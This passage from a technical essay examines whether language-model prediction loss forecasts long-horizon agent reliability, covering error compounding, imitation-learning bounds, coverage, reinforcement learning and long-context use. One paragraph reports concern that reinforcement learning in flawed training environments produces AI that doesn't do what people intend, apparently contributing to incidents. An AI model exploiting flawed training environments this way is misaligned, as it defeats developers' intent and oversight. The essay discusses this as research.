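With e at 0.001, this is 37% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% at 10,000. LeCun wrote that training could reduce e but not eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that aren't autoregressive, meaning they don't generate each token based on the ones they have already produced. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that he repeated this claim in September 2025.

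By this formula, an answer ten times as long needs an e about ten times smaller to have the same chance of success. The Direct Approach has the same trade-off, with excess loss in place of e. The formula would therefore not count against loss as a measure if e fell in proportion to excess loss. But nobody can calculate e from loss alone, because loss doesn't separate harmless departures from the original text, such as "milk" for "tea", from harmful ones, such as `unit_prize` for `unit_price`.

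Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that they cannot be repaired. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself conceded in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption.

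### Errors that gather in a few places

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the constant error rate. They argue that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry most of the risk, while grammar and the preceding text make the rest nearly certain. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

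where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. They put k at about 9% of n, a figure from earlier work on how many tokens depend on distant context.

Concentrating the errors doesn't help by itself. Suppose that the average error rate is still 0.001 and that all the errors fall on the 9% of tokens that are key. Each key token then has an error rate of 0.011. A text of 1,000 tokens has 90 of them and is correct 37% of the time, just as before. What happens at 10,000 tokens depends on how many more key tokens there are:

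| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.004% |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 4% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 26% |
| Not at all beyond 1,000 tokens | 90 | 37% |

The optimistic rows are a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions, but they ran no experiments of their own and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their suggestion is plausible for an essay that develops a single thesis, but less so for an agent moving a company's records, because a database with ten times as many tables probably requires several times as many decisions.

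Independence can fail in either direction. If errors come in bursts of ten, with the same average rate of 0.001 per token, a burst begins once in 10,000 tokens on average, and 37% of texts that long have no errors. Clustering therefore makes more texts error-free, but the remaining texts contain more errors on average. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this kind of clustering because a model that has made a wrong commitment tends to write text that agrees with it.

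On repetitive tasks with a single right answer, accuracy can fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found sudden drops, typically at lengths between 10 and 300, which are far too short to exhaust the model's context. It suggests that errors at different positions reinforce one another. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Its formula, with one adjustable number for the noise and another for the number of plausible wrong tokens, matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions.

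### Errors that the model repairs

The assumption that matters most is that errors are permanent. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, correct and in error, and can move in both directions. Suppose that a correct run falls into error with probability e = 0.001 at each step, and that a run in error returns to the correct state with probability r = 0.1. In the long run, errors must begin as often as they end. If s is the share of time spent in error, then

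(1 − s) × e = s × r, so s = e/(e + r) = 0.001/0.101 ≈ 1%

The share of runs in an error state starts at zero, comes close to 1% within 50 steps, and then stays there however long the runs are. A run of 10,000 steps has about ten errors, each lasting about ten steps. LeCun's formula correctly gives a 0.005% chance that such a run has no errors, but the run has a 99% chance of ending in the correct state.

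The result depends heavily on the repair rate:

| Chance of repair per step | Long-run share of time in error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

All four rows have the same e, the error rate when everything so far is correct, so models from all four could have identical losses on flawless text. Real text contains mistakes, but they are other people's, so they change this only a little. The strongest reason to doubt that loss captures long-horizon coherence is that loss hardly measures the repair rate, which matters as much as the error rate over a long run.

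In *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. Someone defending LeCun could reply that a text with a corrected slip never left the tree of correct answers. That reply preserves the formula but changes the meaning of e, which then counts only errors the model never corrects.

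Some errors cannot be repaired. An agent that has deleted the only copy of the records cannot recover them by noticing the mistake. If one error in 100 is permanent, the rate of permanent errors is about 0.00001 per step, and LeCun's formula applies with that number in place of e. The chance of avoiding a permanent error still falls exponentially with the length of the run, but much more slowly than if no errors could be repaired. It is about 90% over 10,000 steps and about 37% over 100,000.

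The constant repair rate is also a simplification. An agent that garbles the dates in one table can fix them easily at first, but fixing them gets harder once it has built ten reports on that table. Outside help can raise the repair rate. Miranda proposes experiments in which a program checks each step of a proof, so that a model can back up and try again when a step fails.

Errors may also vary in size. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) models each reasoning step as adding a new error and multiplying earlier ones by an amplification factor. If the factor is 0.9 and every new error has the same size, the total never exceeds ten times that size. If the factor is 1.01, a single error grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. Small per-step differences between two models can therefore become very large by the end.

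### When copying an expert is enough

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the learner's error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how well a learner performs after training on a given number of recorded runs by an expert. Behaviour cloning means training a model to predict an expert's actions. Next-token training is an example, where the writer is the expert, the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. Foster, Block and Misra proved that if training minimises logarithmic loss, as it does for language models, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert need not grow with the length of the task.

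They assumed that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, a condition called realizability. To keep length out of the result, the model must also use the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task doesn't mean more to learn, and the total reward for a run must have a fixed maximum, R. A job marked pass or fail satisfies this with R equal to 1. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, with probability at least 1 − δ,

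expert's average reward − learner's average reward ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/m

where |Π| is the number of candidate models. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and δ at 0.01, the learner's success rate is at most 1.5 percentage points below the expert's, whether a run has a hundred steps or a million. Real networks have far more possible settings than that, so the bound for them would require vastly more runs.

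The proof compares whole runs, using the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert at least once during a run. Until the first disagreement, a run by the learner looks exactly like a run by the expert, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate it, even though the learner may later end up in situations the expert never met. A run with any disagreement does worse than the expert by at most R, and a run without one does no worse. The logarithmic loss suits this argument because, by the chain rule, its sum over a run depends on the probability of the whole run. With a loss that only counts wrong actions, the guarantee has an extra factor of T.

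This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. A learner with a given error rate on the expert's states can still do as badly as they showed, but training with logarithmic loss on enough complete runs makes such a learner unlikely. If the total amount of text is fixed, the guarantee does weaken as runs get longer, but in proportion to T rather than T². Making the runs ten times longer leaves a tenth as many of them, which makes the bound ten times larger.

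Unlike the expert in this formula, human writers would not always choose the same word in the same place. Foster and colleagues proved that the guarantee for unpredictable experts is still independent of length if the total reward is limited, but the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√m. If every step earns a reward, the number of runs needed can grow as T², and even an expert who is always available to give corrections cannot improve on this in general. When errors are recoverable, the number grows only as T.

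Foster and colleagues also tested the theory. Networks that learned to control a walking figure or to play the Atari game Beamrider did no worse on longer runs. Each learner had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent what the expert did. In a third test, closer to language, the learner had to close nested brackets in the right order, and its shortfall against the expert grew with sequence length. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer sequences.

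An expert's corrections might also help for another reason. Suppose the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that has only recordings of the expert must master the first action, while one that can ask the expert what to do after a mistake only needs to learn the correction. The example is artificial, but the point applies to programming, where running a test and fixing what fails can be much easier than writing the code correctly the first time.

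The guarantee also requires clean demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if noise corrupts the expert's recorded actions at a rate of about 1/T or more, where T is the number of steps in the task, learning from recordings alone can become exponentially harder as T grows. A rate of 1/T is roughly one bad action per run, or 0.1% of the actions in a 1,000-step task.

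### When no candidate matches the data

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that some candidate matches the expert exactly. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the model's whole runs and the expert's, which is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they never overlap. The unsquared distance limits how far the model's success rate on any pass-or-fail task can fall below the expert's. If the best candidate has a squared distance of ε², training with logarithmic loss can select another whose squared distance is of order T × ε², even with unlimited data.

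Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give a simple example. Take documents of 10,000 symbols, each a 0 or a 1. Ordinary documents are fair coin tosses. One document in 10,000 has a mark at the top and consists entirely of 1s. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1. At θ = 0, it gives 1 a probability of 50% everywhere. At θ = 1, it gives 1 a probability of 73% in marked documents and 50.25% in ordinary ones. Its excess loss per document, averaged over all documents, is then:

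| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From marked documents | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| From ordinary documents | 0 | 0.125 |
| Total | 0.693 | 0.438 |

Training picks θ = 1, which has the lower loss but is the worse model. With θ = 0, the model is perfect on all but one in 10,000 documents. With θ = 1, it still has practically no chance of writing 10,000 1s in a row, and its ordinary documents are slightly wrong throughout. About 60% of them contain more than 5,012 1s, compared with about 40% of real ordinary documents. The marked documents are rare, but each adds thousands of badly predicted tokens to the loss, so predicting them a little better lowers the total loss even though the model becomes less accurate on everything else.

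Errors in this example don't cause other errors, because the probability of each symbol doesn't depend on the symbols before it. The damage still grows with length, so even if exposure bias were harmless in practice, a model could get worse over long runs while its loss improved.

Rohatgi and colleagues found that a training method that compares the candidates in pairs on whole runs can avoid this growth in principle, but it requires far too much computation. Methods that add up a loss token by token cannot avoid a factor of order T in the worst case. Their proof uses models with separate parameters for each position and an extremely small ε², so it doesn't carry over directly to transformers. For a simple class of models with shared parameters, they showed that no fast algorithm can come close to eliminating the growth, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard.

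Jiang and colleagues narrowed the gap in November 2026. For a simple class of models that choose between two symbols, they found a fast algorithm whose factor grows only as the square root of T, the number of tokens in the run. Ignoring constants, the factor for a run of 10,000 tokens is 100, compared with 10,000 for ordinary training. They also showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm that has to pick a model from the class can do better for every number of parameters.

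The growth also depends on how one measures error. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, used the KL divergence over whole runs, which the logarithmic loss minimises. They found that ordinary training comes close to the best candidate at any length, although the error from limited data still grows in proportion to T. They conclude that the factor of T comes from the choice of distance. This is correct, but it gives little reassurance to someone running an agent. In the example above, KL divergence ranks θ = 1 as the better model because it penalises θ = 0 so heavily for one document in 10,000. A user who cares about the share of jobs that go wrong would choose θ = 0.

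### Which assumptions fit language models

Two of the conditions in Foster and colleagues' result fit language models well: transformers use the same parameters at every position, and an agent's job often has a single result that passes or fails. Exact realizability, the condition that the model can represent the true distribution of the text exactly, is much less plausible. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a model of limited size may be unable to represent all the text on the internet, and Cao and Vempala's list of factored numbers shows that even simple text can be too hard for any practical model to predict. Language models therefore fit better with the theory that drops this condition, in which error again grows with length.

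This result describes a worst case, and Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that their notion of mismatch is meaningful for the first stage of training. Over a long enough run, even the best available model may differ so much from human writers that its squared distance is close to 2, and multiplying that by T gives no information. When the mismatch is small, the factor of T may matter little. If ε² is one in a million, a factor of 10,000 raises it only to 0.01. Nobody knows ε² for a real model on a real task, and we can't work it out from the published loss figures.

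## The case that agency comes from training after prediction

The theory of error growth mostly concerns models trained only to predict other people's text. Companies train a model much further before they sell it as an agent, and some researchers think most of its agency comes from that later training. In their view, a base model's loss helps to forecast what a developer could make from it, but two developers could make very different agents from base models with equal loss.

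Kaplan holds a moderate version of this view. He thinks loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage where it learns to predict the next token. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes his objections to a limit based on loss alone. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 scored higher on capability. A developer could also change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Finally, a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of AI that doesn't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments (practice tasks with scoring) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. His worry about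 this shift makes sense only if reinforcement learning can partly substitute for better prediction.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably build smarter AIs without breaking a limit on pre-training perplexity. This is a forecast, not an experimental result, and they say it is unclear how much progress in post-training depends on better base models. They still support a limit as one measure among several.

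The timing of recent progress gives this view some support. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's loss began its rapid fall only in early 2026, so that fall can't explain an acceleration that began more than a year earlier. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause, however.

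### Learning from its own output

Next-token training and reinforcement learning both adjust the model's probabilities, q, but they average over different texts:

next-token training: minimise the average of −ln q(next token | text so far), over text that people wrote

reinforcement learning: maximise the average score, over text that the model writes

In reinforcement learning, q also determines which texts the average covers, so programs with `unit_prize` on line 3 appear in training about as often as the model makes that mistake. Programs that crash on line 40 score zero, while those in which the model has dealt with the mistake get full marks. Training therefore makes successful repairs more likely.

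On-policy distillation removes the same mismatch, using a teacher model as DAgger's expert. By line 40, the teacher's input includes `unit_prize` from the student's program, so the teacher can steer the student towards using that name. An attempt of 10,000 tokens gets feedback on every token, while a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit about the whole attempt. But the method needs a teacher that responds well to the student's mistakes.

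Neither method prepares a model for situations it never reaches in training. An agent trained on two-hour tasks may still run into unfamiliar problems on the second day of a longer one, and a company's real database may be less reliable than the ones used in training. Training on the model's own output removes the mismatch that teacher forcing creates, but it doesn't remove any difference between the training environment and real work.

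### How a reward at the end reaches an early step

Suppose an agent is learning to move a company's records to a new database. The job takes about 200 commands, and the only score comes from a test at the end, which gives 1 if every record has arrived intact and 0 otherwise. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, the agent attempts the job several times, here eight, each time on a fresh copy of the database.

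In four of the attempts, the agent inspects the date format at step 3, before it converts anything. Two of those four succeed, and the other two fail later for unrelated reasons. In the remaining four, the agent skips the inspection, garbles the dates and fails. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is the distance of its score from the average, measured in standard deviations:

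success: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.732

failure: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.577

Training then nudges the network in the direction that increases the following sum, added up over the eight attempts:

advantage × [ln q(x₁) + ln q(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The x's are the tokens the agent wrote. The database's responses are part of the context, but the training objective doesn't include their probabilities. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so in a successful run the inspection at step 3, the last command, and every pointless command in between get equal credit.

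Comparing attempts separates useful steps from pointless ones. The inspection occurs in two successes and two failures, for a total of 2 × 1.732 − 2 × 0.577 = 2.31. Skipping it occurs in four failures, for a total of −2.31. The agent therefore becomes more likely to inspect the dates, even though half of the runs with an inspection failed and nobody told it that step 3 mattered. A pointless command that is equally common in successes and failures totals about zero over many groups.

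Small effects take far longer to learn. If a step raises the chance of success from 25% to 26%, the difference reaches twice its standard error after about 15,000 attempts with the step and 15,000 without it. Developers can reduce the number of attempts needed by also scoring intermediate results, such as whether a backup exists. They can also train a second network to estimate the chance of success from each point in the job, and credit each step with the change in that estimate.

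If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the job. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 57% of groups contain at least one success. That share falls to 8% when the chance is 1%, and to less than 1% when the chance is 0.1%. This kind of training can therefore reinforce only what the model already does occasionally.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, proposed a way to measure whether good outputs are within a model's reach. Let p(y) be the true probability of a whole output y, such as a complete script, and q(y) the probability the model gives it. Their coverage profile is

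Cov(N) = the probability, when y is drawn from p, that p(y)/q(y) ≥ N

Cov(N) is the share of real outputs to which the model assigns a probability at least N times too low, so a lower value means better coverage. If Cov(100) is 0.1, a tenth of what people write is at least 100 times less likely to come from the model than from people.

N is also the number of tries in best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes N attempts and a checker picks the best. The two are connected because a model can't select an output that it never produces. Suppose that a share s of real outputs would succeed at some job. Of these, at least s − Cov(N) are outputs that the model underrates by less than N, and it gives each of them more than 1/N of its true probability. Therefore

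the model's success rate in one attempt ≥ (s − Cov(N))/N

If s is 0.5 and Cov(100) is 0.1, the success rate is at least 0.4%, and 500 attempts will include a success at least 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. For reinforcement learning, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary and that nobody knows the minimal conditions.

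Loss and coverage are both built from the same quantity, ln [p(y)/q(y)]. The excess loss on a whole output is its average, and Cov(N) is how often it reaches ln N. A model can have a good average and still almost never write the thing a job requires. Suppose that engineers write a 1,000-token migration script in one of two ways. Most write a quick version, which fails on this database, and a few write a careful version, which passes:

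| | Engineers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the quick version | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the careful version | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Probability of nonsense | 0 | 0.0999 | 0.65 |
| Excess loss on the whole script | 0 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| Cov(100) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Chance that 100 attempts include the careful version | over 99.9% | 1% | 99% |
| Chance that a group of eight includes it | 57% | 0.08% | 34% |

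Model A has the lower loss because it predicts the common script perfectly, and almost ruling out the rare one adds only 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69, to its loss. The excess loss per token is 0.0007 for A and 0.0011 for B. A developer about to start reinforcement learning should still choose model B, even though most of what it writes is nonsense, because training can teach it to write less nonsense. Model A writes the rare script so seldom that training would have hardly anything to reinforce.

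Chen and colleagues saw a similar divergence when they trained small models on a graph reasoning task. Excess loss kept falling, while coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage was a better predictor than excess loss of which saved versions of a model would do well at best-of-N. They also compared saved versions in pairs, counting how often one gave a real output at least N times the probability that the other did. Choosing a version this way gave a better result than taking the one with the lowest excess loss.

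In general, a low loss guarantees good coverage only for short outputs. If KL is the excess loss on the whole output, meaning the excess loss per token times the length, then

Cov(N) ≤ KL/(ln N − 1)

At an excess loss of 0.001 per token and a length of 460 tokens, N has to be about 270 to guarantee that Cov(N) is at most 0.1. At 4,600 tokens, it has to be about 3 × 10²⁰.

Actual coverage can be much better than this guarantee. A model that gives zero probability to something that occurs in one text out of 1,000 has infinite loss, but it can still cover the other 999 texts well. Larsen and colleagues make the same point with a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable despite having infinite perplexity. Chen and colleagues proved that next-token training can reach good coverage without needing more data for longer outputs, even when the excess loss grows with length.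 In their graph task, the excess loss rose in proportion to length, while coverage stayed about the same.

Like Foster, Block and Misra's result on copying experts, the proof assumes that some candidate model matches the data exactly. It also assumes that training finds the best fit. For a simple class of models, Chen and colleagues showed that ordinary step-by-step training can cover long outputs badly unless the developer rescales the steps. Still, the proof supports next-token training more than it supports using loss as a measure, since a model may have become an excellent starting point for training an agent without its loss showing it.

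### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing good outputs more frequent, the base model limits what the agent can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for such a limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

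For example, a base model that solves each of two problems 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

With that many attempts, a model might guess the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Guessing is not much of a concern in programming, because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues concluded that the methods of the time did not take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model, but they thought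 longer training, or training with many rounds of interaction, might. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did surpass its base model.

The ProRL project replied later in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning can produce solutions the base model doesn't find in any number of attempts. More recent evidence is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model got all 29 wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but solved each of them within 64 attempts when its answers were sampled. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers better, although longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

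Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, asked the same question about agents. They used GRPO in groups of eight to train a model that could search a small collection of paragraphs up to five times per question. Some questions required chained searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the model solved 77 before reinforcement learning and 81 afterwards, gaining five and losing one. A copy trained instead to imitate expert runs on the same training problems solved 73.

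They conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do, but the numbers are too small to establish this. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur about one time in five. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the same model gained three and lost three. A question that a model solves 1% of the time also has a better than even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. The comparison with imitation is firmer, because the reinforcement-trained agent solved nine chained questions that the imitator never solved, and the imitator solved only one that the agent never did. That supports training on the model's own output, whether or not such training adds abilities. The starting model had already had some post-training, so the experiment doesn't measure what it had learned from prediction alone.

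Controlled studies avoid some of these problems by using artificial tasks, so researchers know exactly what the model saw in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had not covered heavily, and only when the practice problems were just beyond the model's existing ability. This would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no such gains in mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well.

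*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial grammar to study how the gains come about. The base model had learned small steps and unreliable fragments of longer chains. Reinforcement learning strengthened the steps and then joined them into complete procedures. But reinforcement learning still depends on what the model has already learned. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned to reason only forwards levelled off at about 60% on harder problems, and models that had learned to reason only backwards levelled off at about 50%. A model that had learned both did better because it could learn which strategy suited which problem.

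Developers often end next-token training with selected mathematics, science and code. This stage, called mid-training, can supply abilities that reinforcement learning later builds on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case where the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved a Qwen model and failed completely on a Llama model. It attributes the difference to Qwen's mid-training, which had already taught the model to correct itself. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with mid-training for agents began about two points ahead on a software benchmark and kept its lead through 20 steps of reinforcement learning. That is too few steps to show what reinforcement learning itself would add.

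*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the dispute may have no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. It proposes measuring, before training, whether the model ever produces full solutions and whether it has the elementary skills they require. This view fits the evidence better than either a fixed ceiling on the model's abilities or unlimited growth in them. Reinforcement learning seems able to build new procedures, but only from skills the base model already has.

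### Many short steps make a long job

The difference between adding an ability and bringing one out also shrinks as jobs get longer. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 100-step job right with probability 0.9, and one wrong step ruins the job. It succeeds once in about 38,000 attempts, so even pass@256 would be under 1%. If training raises the probability to 0.99 per step, the agent succeeds 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, and with enough attempts the whole job, but it succeeded too rarely for anyone to use it for that job.

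Training on the full job would hardly work at first, because all eight attempts would fail in nearly every group. But a ten-step piece succeeds 35% of the time, so 97% of groups would contain a success. A developer can train on short pieces until the steps are reliable and then move on to longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in stages can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Best-of-N therefore requires coverage of the complete job, but reinforcement learning may not, as long as the model covers the pieces and the developer can score them separately.

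How useful loss is for judging agents depends on how far this process can go. If reinforcement learning could only select from complete solutions the base model already produces at a reasonable rate, better agents would eventually require better base models. Loss would then be a useful but imprecise guide to the limit, and Pachocki would be largely right that other methods harness the predictor's intelligence. If a developer can keep joining short skills into longer ones, two models with the same loss can end up with very different time horizons. Loss would then help show whether a model has the skills, but not how many the developer has joined together.

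Larsen and colleagues' forecast depends on today's base models having most of the component skills of AI research, or being able to acquire them in practice. Average prediction loss over general text or code can't show which skills are missing. Repeated attempts at short tasks can give a better indication. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models with a higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, generally also had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. A developer could run the same test on pieces of research work, such as finding the bug that spoiled an experiment, before paying for long training runs.

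## How much of the loss depends on distant context

A long job often requires a fact from much earlier. Suppose an engineer names a backup folder at the top of a log, and a command 20,000 tokens later has to use that name. A model that has kept track of the name gives it a probability of 0.9, and one that has lost track gives it 0.01. If one token in 1,000 depends on a fact like this, the average losses of the two models differ by

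(ln 0.9 − ln 0.01)/1,000 = 4.5/1,000 = 0.0045

The forgetful model can make up for this by predicting the other tokens slightly better, for example by giving them a probability of 0.503 instead of 0.500. It then has the lower loss, even though it would write the wrong folder name 99 times in 100.

A developer who scored both models on the same million tokens could easily measure a difference of 0.0045, but couldn't tell from the average which tokens it came from. How serious this is depends on how much distant text helps prediction in practice.

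### Taking the distant text away

The simplest experiment is to remove or scramble the distant text and measure how much a trained model's loss rises. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) did this with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network common before transformers. Perplexity rose by only about 1% when the network was given just the last 150 words of newspaper text or the last 250 words of Wikipedia text. Shuffling all the words more than 50 back made no difference, but replacing them with unrelated text did. The networks apparently used distant words as a rough guide to the topic and ignored their order. The amount of context that helped also varied greatly between words, from the last ten or so for predicting "the" and "a" to more than 200 for predicting rare words.

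In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) measured how much distant text helped the Routing Transformer predict 220,000 tokens. The model could read 8,192 tokens at once and held the record on a benchmark of old books. On average, text more than 2,000 tokens back hardly improved its predictions, and shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 tokens of that text had little effect on them.

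A few tokens did depend on distant context. Words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier kept getting easier to predict as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, the model used the heading "Chapter IV" to predict "Chapter V" 2,300 tokens later. When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10. A rise of 10 on one token adds about 0.00005 to the average loss over 220,000 tokens.

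They also compared the Routing Transformer with a version whose attention reached only nearby tokens. The Routing Transformer had a perplexity of 33.2 on the benchmark's test books, compared with 38.3 for the local version. Its lead was about the same whether the models were given a short or a long stretch of text, so most of the lead came from better use of nearby text. Despite its lower loss, the Routing Transformer did about as badly as the local version at picking the true continuation of a passage from six candidates, and text more than 2,000 tokens back helped neither model.

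*Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a 2018 proof by Sharan and colleagues that longer context can bring only marginal benefits on average if a text's past carries a limited amount of information about its future. If that amount is at most 1,000 nats, for example, knowing the earlier text can reduce the total loss over the next 10,000 tokens by at most 1,000 nats, or 0.1 nats per token. A model that always sees the last 10,000 tokens has even less to gain from anything earlier. The paper notes that Sun and colleagues' results fit this theory.

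### Newer models use more of it

The 2021 results no longer describe good models. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested four base models from the Llama and Qwen families on 500 books and 500 long scientific documents. They scored the same 32-token passages repeatedly, doubling the amount of preceding text each time. The loss kept falling over twelve doublings without levelling off.

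Each doubling helped less than the one before, in a regular way:

gain from lengthening the context from C to 2C bytes ∝ C^−η

For books, η was between 0.27 and 0.36, depending on the model. At η = 0.3, each doubling of the context brings 81% of the gain from the previous doubling. If this pattern continued indefinitely, half of the possible gain from text more than 1,000 bytes back would come from text more than 10,000 bytes back, and a quarter from text more than 100,000 bytes back. Distant text therefore contributes a good deal in total, but that gain is spread over an enormous amount of text. Lengthening the context from 64 to 128 kilobytes brings about 29% of the gain from lengthening it from 1 to 2 kilobytes, but adds 64 times as much text.

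Lufkin and colleagues also found that the information one passage supplies about the next grows roughly as the 0.6 power of the length of the two passages, and they saw no sign of the fixed limit that Sharan and colleagues' proof assumes. Cutting the earlier text into blocks and shuffling them reduced the information the models got from it, even though the words within each block kept their order and the block next to the passage stayed in place. The reduction was largest with blocks of 24 tokens and more modest with blocks of 2,400.

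The formula above doesn't fit code. In 228 public Python and Rust repositories, the gain per doubling stayed roughly level up to about a kilobyte before it began to fall. We therefore can't use the figures for books to estimate how much of OpenAI's loss on code depends on distant files.

### Which tokens benefit

If distant context mainly helps predict a few tokens, a developer could score those tokens separately. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) supports this possibility. It proposes that for most passages, a short stretch of recent text is enough to predict a valid next token, and it counts a passage as short-context if the last 32 tokens suffice. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) suggests that the benefit is more widespread. When the context doubled, at lengths from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, more than 40% of tokens usually became easier to predict, and fewer became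 harder. But that count doesn't measure the size of the improvements, and small random changes alone would make about half of the affected tokens easier to predict.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports both patterns. It measures a small model's uncertainty about each next token of web text as the context grows. With more context, a larger share of tokens became almost certain, and the rest became slightly less uncertain. The two effects contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty.

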